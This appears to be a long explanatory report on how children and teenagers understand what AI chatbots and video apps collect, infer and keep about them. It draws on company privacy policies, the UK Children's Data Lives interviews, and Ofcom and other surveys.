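# How young people understand AI data collection, ownership and profiling

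## What AI services collect and infer about young people

Chatbots, video apps and other AI services depend on data about their users. A company records what a person types, uploads, watches and taps, and draws conclusions about that person from the records. It uses both the records and the conclusions to answer questions, pick the next clip, sell advertising or build new models. Researchers use the term *datafication* for turning everyday activity into records that a company can store, analyse and sell. *Interactive visualizations for adolescents to understand and challenge algorithmic profiling* (Kondo, Dunnell and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that young people account for roughly 30 to 40 per cent of advertising revenue at three leading social media platforms. Whether a 15-year-old "understands" any of this depends a good deal on which data, and whose access to it, a researcher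 asks about.

### Kinds of data and kinds of privacy

*Data given* are data that a person knowingly hands over, such as a name, a photo, a message to a chatbot, or the birthday a 15-year-old types into a sign-up form. *Data traces* are records that a person's behaviour leaves behind, usually unintentionally, such as the fact that she watched a clip to the end at 11.40 on a school night. *Inferred data* are conclusions that a system draws about a person from data given and data traces. For example, a company might conclude from her viewing that she plays basketball, even though she never told it. Goray and Schoenebeck (2022), in *Youths' Perceptions of Data Collection in Online Advertising and Social Media*, based their interviews with American 10- to 17-year-olds on a call for research to look beyond the data that children hand over on purpose.

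Systems can infer sensitive traits, such as religion or sexuality, without recording them. Goray and Schoenebeck recount that Facebook used to attach advertising labels such as "LGBT community" and "Quran" to its users. A system can assign such labels by finding that a user's interests resemble those of a group. This is called affinity profiling. *Algorithmic profiling* is the broader term for automatically building a picture of a person to predict or influence what they do.

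There are also different kinds of privacy, depending on who has access to the information. *Interpersonal privacy* is control over what other people can see. Waechter and Livingstone, reporting on a European survey of young people's digital skills, quote a British teenager who keeps one Instagram account for wider contacts and another for about 20 close friends. *Institutional privacy* is control over what schools, health services and governments hold and use, such as the searches a pupil makes on her school laptop. *Commercial privacy* is control over what companies collect, infer and sell. Waechter and Livingstone quote a Czech teenager who looked at a computer in an online shop and then saw computer adverts everywhere. The British teenager's second account limits what her classmates can see, but Instagram still has the data from both accounts.

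### The path of a chatbot message

Suppose a 16-year-old opens ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, on a free personal account and asks how to stop feeling sick with nerves before basketball matches.

OpenAI already has the details she gave at sign-up, which include a name, contact details and date of birth, according to its *Europe privacy policy* (2026). When she sends her question, OpenAI also collects its content, her IP address, her device and browser, the time and the features she used, and it works out a rough location from the IP address. It also estimates her age. According to its help page *Ads in ChatGPT*, the signals it uses include the age she stated, how long the account has existed, the hours when she usually uses it, her usage patterns over time and the general topics she discusses. The "under 18" label on her account, which determines several of the steps below, may therefore be inferred.

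The exchange then stays in her chat history, on servers belonging to OpenAI and its service providers, until she deletes it. OpenAI then removes it within 30 days, unless the company has already stripped it of identifying details and separated it from her account. It may also keep a chat longer for security or legal reasons. If she had used a "temporary chat", the conversation would not have appeared in her history, though OpenAI might still have kept a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes.

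A chatbot's memory feature carries details from one conversation into later ones. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* describes two mechanisms. A saved memory is a stored note, such as "plays basketball", that is kept separately from the chat it came from. The other mechanism draws relevant details from past conversations and updates them as new ones arrive. Depending on plan and region, memory can also use uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail. Deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a saved memory that came from it, so a young person who wants the information removed would have to delete both.

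A person may read the message, though probably nobody will. OpenAI lets authorised staff and contractors open a user's content to investigate abuse or a security incident, provide support, handle legal matters, or improve its models. Opting out of model training removes only the last of these grounds. Google is more explicit that review is routine for some Gemini chats. Under its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), reviewers check a subset of conversations for low-quality, inaccurate or harmful answers. Google disconnects chats from the user's account before sending them to outside reviewers, and keeps reviewed chats for up to three years even if the user has deleted their history. The text of a disconnected chat can still identify someone. Contract workers reviewing chats for Meta told reporters that they routinely saw identifying details, and the reporters identified at least one person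 from the material.

Her message may also be used for *model training*, which means adjusting an AI model on examples so that its later answers improve. Unlike memory, training does not store the message under her name, but language models can memorise personal details in their training data and repeat them, and there is no practical way to trace what one message contributed. OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT* confirms that the setting that allows training, "Improve the model for everyone", is on by default for personal accounts. Turning it off keeps new conversations out of training but does not apply to old ones. Even after a user opts out, pressing thumbs up or thumbs down on an answer may send the whole conversation into training, according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*. Memory and training have separate settings, so turning off one does not turn off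 the other.

The newest step is advertising, which OpenAI began testing in the United States on 9 February 2026 and has since extended to some other regions. Adverts appear for people on its Free plan and on Go, a paid plan. The system that picks an advert uses the current conversation and, with personalisation on, may also use past chats, memory and the user's earlier behaviour towards adverts. OpenAI does not place adverts next to conversations about health, mental health or politics, and it gives advertisers only totals, such as views and clicks, never the chats. PPC Land (2026), an advertising trade publication, reported that OpenAI's American privacy policy of 30 April 2026 was the first in which the company stated explicitly that it receives purchase data from advertisers and shares some user information with outside marketing partners. The advertising step should not apply to the 16-year-old,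 because OpenAI does not show adverts to accounts that it identifies as under 18, but her 19-year-old brother on the same free plan may well see them.

### What the companies do by default

Other companies' chatbots handle messages in much the same way, with different settings. In *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) at Stanford hand-coded 28 documents from six American developers, mostly as they stood in May 2025, against principles drawn largely from California's privacy law. They concluded that all six developers appear to train on users' chats by default. In *Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images*, Barrett (2026) reported in September 2026 that most major chatbots use consumer conversations for training unless the user opts out.

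Anthropic, which makes Claude, was the last of the six to change. Until September 2025 it trained only on the chats of people who had explicitly agreed. *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025) documented that the new terms allow Anthropic to train on chats unless the user disables the setting. Anthropic did show existing users a pop-up, though, and required them to choose by 8 October 2025 if they wanted to keep using Claude (Anthropic, 2025).

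| Chatbot | Trains on personal chats by default? | How long the company keeps chats | Treatment of under-18s | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | Yes | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days, with exceptions | Training on by default; no adverts | OpenAI, late 2026 |
| Gemini (Google) | Yes, for adults | 18 months unless the user changes it; up to 3 years for reviewed chats | Training only if the teenager opts in (2025) | Google, October 2026; King and colleagues |
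| Claude (Anthropic) | Yes, since September 2025 | 5 years if the user allows training, otherwise 30 days | No accounts | King and colleagues |
| Copilot (Microsoft) | Yes | Not indefinitely | No training on signed-in under-18s | King and colleagues |
| Meta AI | Yes | No fixed limit | Accounts from 13; no separate training rule stated | King and colleagues |
| Nova (Amazon) | Apparently, from a notice in the chat window | Some chats indefinitely | Unclear | King and colleagues |

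The entries for Microsoft, Meta and Amazon are based on policies from May 2025. Companies revise these policies often, and several changed while the Stanford team was reading them. The paper is also inconsistent in places. King and colleagues write that Amazon accepts users from 13, but their summary table says it doesn't accept under-18s. They also place Google among the companies without a clear way to opt out of training, but the table lists one. By October 2026 Gemini clearly had an opt-out, a setting called "Keep activity". With that setting off, Google still stores new chats for 72 hours, and human reviewers may still see them for safety reasons. All of these policies are written by the companies themselves and describe what a company allows itself to do, often in words like "may", so an outsider cannot use them to check what it actually does.

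AI companies differ widely in how they handle teenagers' data. Microsoft does not train on a signed-in 16-year-old's chats. In March 2025, Google saved activity by default only for adults, and under-18s had to turn saving on themselves (Google, 2025). OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* lists model training as on by default when a parent links an account to a teenager's, along with extra filtering of sensitive content and, where available, saved memories. Parents can turn training off for the teenager but cannot read the conversations. OpenAI's *Strong Teen Safety Protections* states that adverts are "not currently" shown to teens, which leaves room for the policy to change. OpenAI therefore treats under-18s differently from adults for content and advertising, but not for training.

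Defaults matter because most people never change them, as King and colleagues note from research on choice. They also object to the wording "Improve the model for everyone" because they think it makes opting out feel antisocial. They point out that business customers get the opposite default, since companies generally leave their chats out of training unless the customer agrees. OpenAI also does not train by default on accounts under its education plan, ChatGPT Edu. A student's essay question can therefore fall under opposite rules depending on whether she types it into a university account or her own.

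### How a video feed builds a profile

A video app such as TikTok or YouTube can build a profile of a person who only watches, whereas a chatbot user has to type something.

A toy version shows how. Suppose an app keeps one number for each topic, between 0 and 1, standing for how interested the viewer seems to be. After every clip it updates the basketball number by this rule:

new score = 0.9 × old score + 0.1 × (1 if the viewer watched a basketball clip, otherwise 0)

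A new user's score starts at 0. After one basketball clip it is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.10. After a second it is 0.9 × 0.10 + 0.1 = 0.19, and after a third 0.27. After *n* basketball clips in a row, it is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which passes one half at the seventh clip and reaches about 0.65 at the tenth. She has not pressed "like", followed anyone or searched for anything, so the score is inferred data that comes entirely from data traces.

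The basketball score also falls when she watches other things, but slowly. If her next ten clips are about cooking, it drops to about 0.23, still well above where it began. If the app shows more basketball to anyone scoring over 0.5, she gets more chances to watch it, which pushes the score up again. Her score then partly reflects what the app has already shown her.

Real systems are far larger. They track many signals at once, such as how long a person lingers on a clip, and they learn the weights from the behaviour of enormous numbers of users, whereas in the toy rule the weights are picked by hand. Goray and Schoenebeck describe collaborative filtering, in which a person's profile also depends partly on what similar users do, including strangers.

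Kondo and colleagues asked 27 adolescents aged 12 to 16 to request their viewing records from YouTube, TikTok and Netflix. The histories ranged from 100 to 60,000 videos and covered up to five years. TikTok's files contained little more than web links and times, not even titles. The researchers looked up the caption behind each link, used a language model to put the descriptions into a common form, converted them into numbers, and placed videos on similar themes close together. This was enough to draw a labelled map of a teenager's interests. Kondo and colleagues think that platforms group content in a broadly similar way, but with much more data.

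### How many young people use chatbots

Most young people in the United States have now used a chatbot. Common Sense Media, a non-profit that studies children's media, surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,211 Americans aged 9 to 17 for its 2026 census. Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) reports that 65 per cent of them, and 77 per cent of the teenagers, had ever used AI in their free time. Forty-seven per cent of teenagers and 26 per cent of those aged 9 to 12 did so at least weekly. In both age groups, those who had used AI the day before the survey had spent about an hour on it. These figures exclude use for lessons, because the survey asked only about free time.

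The most popular chatbots require users to be at least 13, yet 36 per cent of 9-year-olds and 55 per cent of 11-year-olds had used a chatbot or an AI companion (a chatbot made to act as a friend or partner). Some of this use is within the rules, since Google opened Gemini to under-13s in May 2025, but much of it probably is not. OpenAI states that it does not knowingly collect personal data from children under 13, but a 10-year-old who enters a false birth year produces the same records as anyone else, and any teenage protections she gets depend on OpenAI guessing her age from her behaviour.

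### How researchers measure what young people understand

Researchers have three main ways of finding out how much of all this young people grasp, and the answer can shift with the method.

The cheapest way to measure young people's understanding is self-rating, in which they judge their own knowledge or skill. The ySKILLS survey, described by Waechter and Livingstone, used such questions with 12- to 17-year-olds in six European countries between 2021 and 2023. In it, 83 per cent said it was mostly or very true that they knew how to adjust privacy settings. Self-ratings suit large samples and are easy to repeat each year, but they measure confidence as much as knowledge. Teenagers who have never heard of inferred data cannot notice that they don't understand it.

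The same survey also tested knowledge by asking whether everyone gets the same information when they search for things online. They do not, because services tailor results to the person. Of those surveyed, 58 per cent answered correctly, 13 per cent answered wrongly, and 29 per cent were unsure or did not understand the question. Some of the correct answers will have been lucky guesses. If everyone who answered wrongly was guessing, and guesses split evenly, then about another 13 per cent guessed right and only some 45 per cent knew the answer. Adjusting settings is mostly a matter of interpersonal privacy, while tailored search results concern commercial privacy, so the gap between the 83 per cent who rated themselves highly on the first and the 58 per cent who answered correctly on the second does not measure overconfidence. A teenager could rightly rate herself highly on adjusting settings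 and still know little about tailored results. A fair test of overconfidence would need a self-rating and a knowledge question on the same subject.

Interviews and observation reveal the reasoning behind people's answers and can uncover misconceptions that researchers might not think to ask about in a questionnaire. Goray and Schoenebeck asked 21 young people what they thought companies knew about them, compared the replies with the companies' privacy policies, and showed participants an example of an advertising profile to see how they reacted. Kondo and colleagues interviewed 27 adolescents while they explored maps of their own viewing. Both studies were too small to show how common any belief is. Kondo's participants also had to be willing to request years of viewing history and share it with strangers, which may well have excluded the teenagers who worry most about their data.

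## What young people know about chatbot data

The most detailed evidence comes from *Children's Data Lives*, a British study that returns to many of the same children every year. Revealing Reality, a social research agency, runs it for the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator. The ICO published the third round in August 2026, according to the researchers' post *The digital umbilical* (Revealing Reality, 2026). In the second round, only a small number of the children actively used AI. In the third, almost all of them did, and hardly any had thought about what happened to the things they typed.

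### Thirty children, filmed at home

Between October 2025 and January 2026 the researchers interviewed 30 children aged 8 to 17 across the four nations of the UK. They filmed the interviews in the children's homes, with family members taking part, and sometimes talked to a child with friends or cousins. They also went through the apps the children used and recorded what each app asked for and which settings were on by default. Nineteen children were taking part for the third year running, six had joined in earlier years and five were new.

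The researchers chose families that differed in wealth and in how strict the parents were about devices. The sample included a child in foster care, children with long-term health conditions and children with special educational needs.

Because children find "data" an abstract subject, the interviews began with everyday life and moved from there to data. The researchers also looked at the apps, so they could see a child's privacy settings and ask what she thought they did, whereas the European survey described earlier relied on teenagers' own reports that they could adjust theirs. Having parents in the room helped too. Jack, who is 9, said he hadn't used AI, but his mother later found him talking to a flirtatious chatbot and restricted his apps. Unless he had only just started, a questionnaire would have recorded him as a non-user.

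Most of the children used AI for schoolwork or for fun, and ChatGPT was the most popular service. Liam, 10, used AI to make a picture of a dog carrying a fridge on its back. Several children photographed homework questions and had an app called GauthAI answer them. Others used the AI summaries at the top of Google's search results or the assistant inside Snapchat. A smaller group asked AI for personal advice.

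### Not knowing how it works, and not knowing where the data goes

Revealing Reality found that the children knew what AI could do but not how it worked. Jamie, 17, could describe a chatbot writing essays and making posters but had no idea how it did this. Mason, 15, thought a question brings up "an answer that's been pre-placed" and wondered how anyone had managed to put in all the questions.

Not knowing how a language model works isn't necessarily a privacy problem. Many adults who handle their data carefully couldn't explain one either. To judge a chatbot's privacy, users need to know whether the company keeps a conversation, whether it connects the conversation to them, whether a person might read it, and whether it may be used for training. Revealing Reality often treats these two kinds of knowledge together, and some of the quotations in the study are only about how the technology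 works.

Mason's theory does connect the two, though. If a chatbot only retrieves answers that somebody wrote in advance, the company has no obvious reason to want the user's question. Umar, 16, had a more accurate idea, that ChatGPT gets its answers from the internet. He also saw information as mostly coming to him, though he acknowledged that ChatGPT might remember his conversations.

When the researchers asked, some of the children guessed correctly that their information was stored. Celeste, 14, who was on a programme for high-achieving girls, said hers "probably gets saved into some database" and that she had never bothered to think about it before. She was not especially worried. So a child can know, or at least guess, that a company keeps her chats and still share a lot.

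The youngest children were unsure whether they were dealing with a machine. Jordan, 9, and his cousin Siena, 11, discussed this in front of the researchers. One idea was that the chatbot "could be a human". Another was that a robot answers most of the time and a person sometimes takes over. ChatGPT doesn't write its replies this way, but the idea is closer than many teenagers' accounts to the fact that staff or contractors at AI companies read some conversations, usually later and without the user knowing. A parent who tells the cousins that there is no person there will correct their mistake about who writes the replies, but may lead them to think that nobody ever reads the conversations.

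### Shiv and the training setting

Shiv, 12, thought harder than most of the others about how ChatGPT had changed. He had noticed that it had improved, and he thought this was because OpenAI had grown and was putting in more effort. He also believed the company wanted to get as many people as possible "hooked" and make money from them.

When Shiv looked at his settings with the researchers, "Improve the model for everyone" was on. This default setting lets OpenAI train on a user's chats. Shiv thought it used "mistakes to improve the software in general" and did not connect it with his own chats.

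His reading is reasonable. Software companies have long asked users to send crash reports to help improve their products, and the label doesn't mention conversations or training. King and colleagues objected that the wording pressures users not to opt out, but Shiv didn't feel that pressure because, although he understood that OpenAI was improving something, he misunderstood what data it was using.

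Shiv was cynical about OpenAI. He knew that it wanted his attention and that attention led to profit, but his explanation of how the business worked left out what he typed. He was 12, below ChatGPT's minimum age, and used it for homework and family tasks. With the setting on, OpenAI could use those conversations for training.

It is hard to say whether he would have switched the setting off if he had understood it, and Celeste's case is a reason to doubt that he would have. Either way, the setting being on was not evidence that he had agreed to anything.

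### Umar and what ChatGPT "knows"

Umar used ChatGPT for about three hours a week, more than any other app on his phone except TikTok. He asked it for help with his A-levels and, while gaming, used the voice feature to "vent" about arguments with his friends. He didn't think it knew anything about him. He had made the account under his real name and never opened the settings.

When the researchers pressed him, Umar said he had told the chatbot that he went fishing, "and that's it". He then remembered mentioning his A-levels and worked out for himself that this might give it some idea of his age, but decided that it probably wasn't "smart enough". OpenAI does in fact estimate users' ages, partly from the topics they discuss.

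He seems to have counted only facts he remembered announcing about himself, such as fishing. He overlooked the name on his account, perhaps because he gave it to a sign-up page rather than to the chatbot. He had mentioned his A-levels as background to a request for help. He saw his hours of venting as just talking, though they probably revealed more about his temper, friendships and evenings than anything else did. In the terms set out earlier, he recognised some of his data given, forgot the rest, and doubted that the system could produce inferred data at all.

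Those conversations included information about other people. Frankie, 14, also asked ChatGPT how to settle arguments with friends. When a child tells a chatbot about an argument, they share information about the friend, who has no say in it and no setting to change. None of the children quoted in the study raised this as a concern.

### Murray and the person who might be reading

Murray, 13, had struggled with his mental health for years and was barely attending school. He felt that adults, doctors and mental health professionals had not helped. One day, feeling very low, he asked ChatGPT how to improve his mood. He gave his age and location because he thought that sharing more would get him better advice. ChatGPT appealed to him partly because no human was involved. He told the researchers that it had no opinion, and that he had felt no human could give him the answer he needed.

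Afterwards he panicked, thinking he might have been writing to a real person who could contact somebody and have him taken away from his parents. He told his father, who explained that AI does not work like that and draws on information already out there. His father also said he was proud of him for trying to find help. The father was not concerned about what might happen to the data.

The study's second draft gives two versions of what set off Murray's panic. In the main account, he simply began to fear that a human was there. In the short profile at the back, he became anxious when the chatbot told him it might have to disclose his information if it had concerns. The second version makes his fear much more sensible, since a 13-year-old who is told this would naturally wonder who would pass on what he had written. A chatbot's statements about its own procedures are poor evidence of what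 the company does, because the model generates them in the same way as its other answers.

Murray was mistaken in thinking that a live person was answering him, and his father was right to say so. But his father explained only where the answers come from, not that OpenAI keeps the message, may let staff read it and may train on it. Murray came away feeling that he had been "so stupid" to ask. He had learnt that nobody was coming to take him away, but the study does not record him learning anything about what had happened to his age, his location and his account of his state of mind.

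### The harms that children imagine

When the children in the study worried about their information, they usually pictured a particular person doing something bad with it. Murray feared someone would report his family. Farah, 11, feared people could find her location and stalk or kidnap her. Isaac, 15, feared hackers would take his game data.

The case of Dina, 17, shows how this way of thinking can miss the more ordinary problem. She had begun asking ChatGPT about exercise and weight loss the year before, and by the third round she had many more chats about dieting, calories and her body. Two recent ones were titled "weight gain concern" and "lower stomach fat causes". People ask search engines questions like these every day, but a year of them in one account is close to a health record. Anyone reading the titles could conclude that she was anxious about her weight, even if she had never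 written that. Her mother was worried about exactly this, but blamed social media and did not mention AI.

Dina had not considered what a separate fitness app did with her data until she read its privacy policy during the research and found that the company could send her details to the United States. She said she felt fine, and also "a bit shocked". When asked what might go wrong, she suggested identity theft. She felt that something was off before she had a clear idea of what it was, and the harm she named was again a crime by a stranger, although the policy described what the company itself could do.

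Erin, 16, is careful in the same partial way. She kept her social media accounts private, but the researchers thought she seemed unaware that she might be sharing data with the platforms themselves. She also photographed returned test papers and put them through GauthAI to see where she had gone wrong. This gave a homework company a fairly precise record of her mistakes, which she had no particular reason to think of as private.

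### Why a chat draws out more than a form

Most companies still collect names and dates of birth with forms. A form has a fixed set of questions, so people can see what the company wants, leave optional boxes empty, or lie. The children in the study were used to lying about their ages, and Mason routinely added a couple of years to his when signing up to apps. They were less wary with chatbots. Murray, for example, volunteered his real age and location to ChatGPT.

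One reason young people give chatbots personal information is that extra detail tends to get them a more fitting answer, whereas an extra fact on a sign-up form gets them nothing. Murray was right about this. Some children also learn to do it as a technique. Isaac recalled that a teacher, after catching pupils with obviously AI-written work, had suggested telling the chatbot something like "I'm a year 10 student" so that the answer would sound right. Advice on writing good prompts is usually to supply context, and a young person's context is largely personal information, so the advice can encourage disclosure even when nobody intends it to.

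Revealing Reality judged that Umar was sharing in return for support rather than information. He said ChatGPT was like having "someone cheering for you". It often took his side against his friends, and he felt that it understood his games while his mother neither understood nor cared about them. This matters for privacy because someone who wants company, unlike someone who wants an answer, has no natural point at which to stop sharing.

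A chatbot also lacks things that make people hold back with each other, such as impatience and slow replies. Shiv liked that it would never get fed up with him, unlike his mother, who would remind him that she had explained the same thing a thousand times. Hamza, 10, talked to Snapchat's built-in AI when his friends were slow to respond, and had started to be annoyed that friends and cousins didn't "reply like AI". Speaking also takes less effort than typing. If Umar talked for only one of his three weekly hours, at an ordinary speed of about 130 words a minute, he would give OpenAI some 7,800 words a week, far more than he gave when he signed up.

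Conversations with chatbots can drift from schoolwork to personal matters. Children of the Digital Age's *When Children Turn to AI Chatbots for More Than Homework* (2026), an article by an online safety group, gives the invented example of a pupil who gets help with a maths problem and then asks why a friend has stopped speaking to them. The pupil never decides to use a counselling service, and no new consent screen appears when the subject changes. A form would have to ask about friendships openly, and somebody would probably object. Ofcom's *Artificial Intimacy* (2026), a discussion paper on AI companions from the UK's communications regulator, also raises concerns that go beyond single messages to how an exchange develops over time, as the chatbot adapts to earlier conversations and offers reassurance.

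This explanation rests on what a few children said about themselves. The study did not compare matched groups of children answering the same questions by form and by chatbot, so it could not measure the difference. The effect also does not seem to be universal. Daniel, 13, used ChatGPT only when he was stuck on his work, asked it for methods rather than answers, and limited data sharing where he could. Most of the children used AI fairly lightly. Murray told ChatGPT something serious even though he had used it only a few times. But he was in distress and had given up on the other people he might have told, and he might have typed the same things into a search engine.

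### What a sample of 30 can show

Small studies are good at showing that a behaviour exists, unless it is rare. If one child in ten confides in a chatbot, the chance that a random sample of 30 children includes none who do is 0.9³⁰, or about 4 per cent. If only one in a hundred does, the chance is 0.99³⁰, or about 74 per cent, so a small study may miss rare but serious cases.

The study is much worse at showing how common something is. Revealing Reality says that "a small number" used AI for personal support, and at least four of the 30 children (Umar, Murray, Dina and Frankie) took personal matters to ChatGPT. Even in a random sample, four out of 30 would be compatible with a true figure of anywhere from about 4 to 31 per cent. This sample was not random, because the researchers picked families for variety and all of them were willing to be filmed at home.

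The strongest finding is that none of the 30 children could say precisely how AI platforms collected and used information. If one child in ten could do so, a random sample of 30 would contain none only about 4 per cent of the time. Twenty-five of the 30 had also taken part in earlier rounds of a study about their data, which, if it had any effect, should have made them better informed than other children their age. It is therefore fairly safe to conclude that very few British children could have given such an account in the winter of 2025 to 2026. However, "precisely" is a demanding standard. Murray's father did not give a full account either, and without a comparison group of adults the study cannot show that the problem is specific to young people.

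The camera probably also affected what the children said. When the researchers talked to Mason and his friends about getting round age restrictions, the boys laughed, covered their faces and tried to trick each other into confessing. Children who are that guarded about adult content may be just as guarded about what they tell a chatbot, so the study may well have missed some personal use.

### What young people tell chatbots, according to surveys

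In August and September 2026 Ofcom surveyed 2,004 British children aged 8 to 17 and their parents. Children of the Digital Age reports that 81 per cent of the children who use the internet had used a chatbot in the previous six months. Of those users, 53 per cent had used one for schoolwork and 9 per cent for company or someone to talk to, and children could give more than one reason. Telecompaper's *Young people leading use of AI chatbots in UK* adds that 35 per cent of the child users used a chatbot every day, but it gives the 81 per cent figure for 11- to 17-year-olds only. The headline of Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026) gives no age range.

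If the wider age range is right, roughly 7 per cent of all children online (9 per cent of 81 per cent) had turned to a chatbot for company. That is about two in every 30, which fits reasonably well with the handful in the home interviews.

But company is a narrow thing to ask about. Umar would presumably have ticked that box, since he said he went to ChatGPT when he needed a conversation. Murray, who wanted advice, and Dina, who wanted calorie counts and weight-loss tips, might truthfully have left it empty, although both told ChatGPT things that most people would regard as more sensitive than Umar's quarrels over a game. Children of the Digital Age makes a similar point about children who seek advice and do not think of it as companionship. The share of child users who disclose something personal is therefore more likely to be above 9 per cent than below it.

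Autonomy Institute's *Me, myself and AI*, a survey of young people in the UK published in December 2025, found that two in five had used an AI companion for emotional advice or therapeutic support, and one in ten reported intimate or sexual interactions with one. The first figure is much higher than Ofcom's 9 per cent, but both could be right. Ofcom asked about company rather than emotional advice, surveyed a different group of people, and counted only the previous six months. Any single figure for how many young people "confide in AI" depends mostly on the wording of the question.

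The same survey found that half of young people were comfortable discussing their mental health with a *confidential* AI companion. The question presupposed confidentiality, which is in doubt, so the result shows that many young people would accept the idea if someone guaranteed their privacy. It does not show whether they believe the chatbots they already use are confidential, or whether they would still be comfortable after learning what a company may do with their chats.

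Trust was lower than use. Only one in four said that they trusted their AI companion "completely" or "quite a bit". Trust can mean several things here. A young person may doubt the advice and never think about the data, or may worry about the data and want the advice anyway. Umar knew that ChatGPT could be inaccurate but still talked to it. To separate these concerns, a survey would have to ask about accuracy and confidentiality in two questions, and then check what respondents think the company does with a chat. These figures cover what young people do with chatbots and how they feel about them, while the home interviews explore what they believe happens to their chats afterwards. Combining the two would take a large sample and a few factual questions of the kind that Shiv got wrong.

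### What parents can pass on

Some of the survey evidence comes from parents rather than young people. The ICO's *One click too many* (2026) reports as its main result that 75 per cent of parents polled feared their children weren't making safe choices online. In the same poll, 88 per cent thought children should start learning about online privacy between the ages of 4 and 11.

These figures measure worry and opinion, and parents may worry even when their child is sensible. They also cover online choices in general, with no separate figure for chatbots. Still, the home interviews support starting that early, because the most basic confusion about what a chatbot is appeared among 9- to 11-year-olds. Several children under 13 were using ChatGPT, some on a parent's phone. Jordan used his mother's, and when the researchers asked whom he would go to for advice, he said ChatGPT.

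Emily Keaney, the ICO's deputy commissioner, said that many families had never been shown how to talk to their children about online privacy. The ICO's campaign asks parents to talk regularly with their children about privacy, choose carefully what to share, and check the settings on new devices and apps. This advice is sound for a sign-up page but harder to apply to a chatbot, because children keep sharing information throughout the conversation and parents have to know that the setting "Improve the model for everyone" applies to their child's homework.

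## What young people know about algorithmic profiling

Someone who confides in a chatbot at least knows that she has typed something, but watching videos doesn't feel like giving out information. The app still builds a profile of the viewer, much as the toy app's basketball score rose with every clip.

Understanding algorithmic profiling means knowing several separate things. Suppose a 14-year-old's feed fills up with basketball. She may notice that it differs from her friends' feeds and work out that this is because of what she has been watching. She may or may not also realise that the company can guess things she never showed it, such as her age, that records about her can pass between companies, and that those records can outlast her interest in basketball. Large surveys mostly measure whether young people notice that their feeds are personalised, and the results are fairly encouraging.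 The evidence on whether they understand inference, transfer and storage is less encouraging. It comes mainly from interviews, and much of it is from 2021.

### Noticing that a feed is personal

The best British figures are in Ofcom's *Children and Parents* (2025). Ofcom asked children whether they knew that some apps and sites use algorithms to choose content for each user, based on information such as the user's age and what they have looked at before. In 2024, 63 per cent of 8- to 17-year-olds said they knew, up from 59 per cent in 2023. The figure was 44 per cent among 8- and 9-year-olds and 81 per cent among 16- and 17-year-olds. About three-quarters of children in professional and managerial households said they did, compared with about six in ten in other households.

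These figures probably overstate awareness, because the question describes the practice before asking whether the child knows about it. A 9-year-old who has never thought about it can find the description plausible and say yes. The description does help children who have noticed the pattern but never learnt the word "algorithm". In both cases, a child who says yes has recognised the idea but might not have been able to explain it unprompted.

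More recent interviews show how uneven this recognition can be. The latest round of Ofcom's *Children's Media Lives* followed 17 children between November 2025 and March 2026, using home visits and, for most of them, diaries and screen recordings. Zak, 15, had Taylor Swift all over his TikTok, Instagram and X feeds. Caleb, 9, talked about "the algorithm" bringing up his recommendations. But Angus, 13, said of his feed "I don't really know what I'm getting", and listed football, adverts and other people's reposts. Many of the children struggled to describe what they watched and often called it "random", so a child may not recognise a feed as closely tailored even when it looks that way to a researcher.

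Personalisation is harder to notice in search results, because people normally see only their own. In the ySKILLS survey of 2021 to 2023, 58 per cent of teenagers correctly rejected the statement that everyone gets the same information when they search. Waechter and Livingstone conclude from this that teenagers' commercial privacy literacy is "fairly low", but one question is limited evidence for that. Ofcom's newer figures, from 2024, cover feeds, so they don't show whether teenagers have since learnt more about search.

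### Linking the feed to one's own behaviour

Some teenagers in the 2025–26 interviews could say how their own actions had shaped their feeds. Niamh, 16, had reposted a clip of a singer's concert because she wanted to go. She thought her reposts and likes brought her more similar posts, and found this "pretty cool". Amira, 15, said that when she likes a Korean drama, her recommendations fill up with others.

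Both girls credited things they had done on purpose, and neither mentioned how long she watched a clip. One day, Niamh's phone showed TikTok open until five in the morning, and she told the researchers she must have fallen asleep with it running. A system that measures watch time could wrongly count those hours as strong interest in whatever was playing.

Half of British 8- to 17-year-olds have used a button such as "not interested" or "hide" to see less content they don't want, according to Ofcom's *Children's Online Experiences* (2026). Among 8- to 12-year-olds, use of the "not interested" button rose from 31 to 37 per cent between spring and late 2025. A 12-year-old girl said she pressed it on videos that were too sad, and that they then came up less often. She understood that her actions change the feed, but didn't mention that each press also gives the company a record of something that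 bothers her.

Children can also recognise profiling in one part of an app and miss it in another. In *Don't make assumptions about me!*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2022) interviewed 48 UK children aged 7 to 13 for about an hour each in November and December 2021. The children first did everyday tasks on YouTube on their own devices, such as finding a favourite video and choosing what to watch next, while the researchers asked about what came up. The children then watched two short videos about Lola, a 10-year-old who learns how YouTube uses data. The videos show YouTube as a magic pot and her data as bottles of elixir that go into it.

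All 48 participants knew that YouTube collected what they watched and searched for, and all were fine with it because they thought YouTube needed this data to find videos for them. They answered after the first video had listed those kinds of data, so their answers are weaker evidence of what they already knew. Only 17 thought that autocomplete, the list of suggested search terms, could influence what they searched for. Many picked a term from the list without fully realising how YouTube had produced it.

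### Grasping that a company infers traits

Most of the children interviewed described inference as guessing. One reasoned that YouTube would assume someone who only watched videos for Year 7 pupils was a child. Another pointed out that watching videos in a language makes it obvious that you speak it. Both explained correctly how a company infers data from data traces. A few children overestimated what YouTube could infer, believing that it could find out exact facts, such as their names and their parents' jobs. One of them thought it was unlikely to get anything wrong. Umar, the 16-year-old who doubted that ChatGPT was "smart enough" to guess his age, underestimated what AI can infer.

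The children knew less about how the guessing works. Most thought that a computer, a robot or "an AI" did it, but only 11 of the 48 had any awareness that algorithms were involved. Many of these 11 imagined an algorithm as a set of exact instructions. Asked why YouTube might show stereotyped content to boys and girls, one child suggested that it was "set to only give certain contents to certain groups of people".

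Collaborative filtering recommends what similar users watched, so it can show a girl make-up tutorials without a written rule about girls or a record of her sex. A child who thinks the system follows such a rule might reasonably expect the stereotyping to stop if she left the "gender" box blank when signing up, but it might continue.

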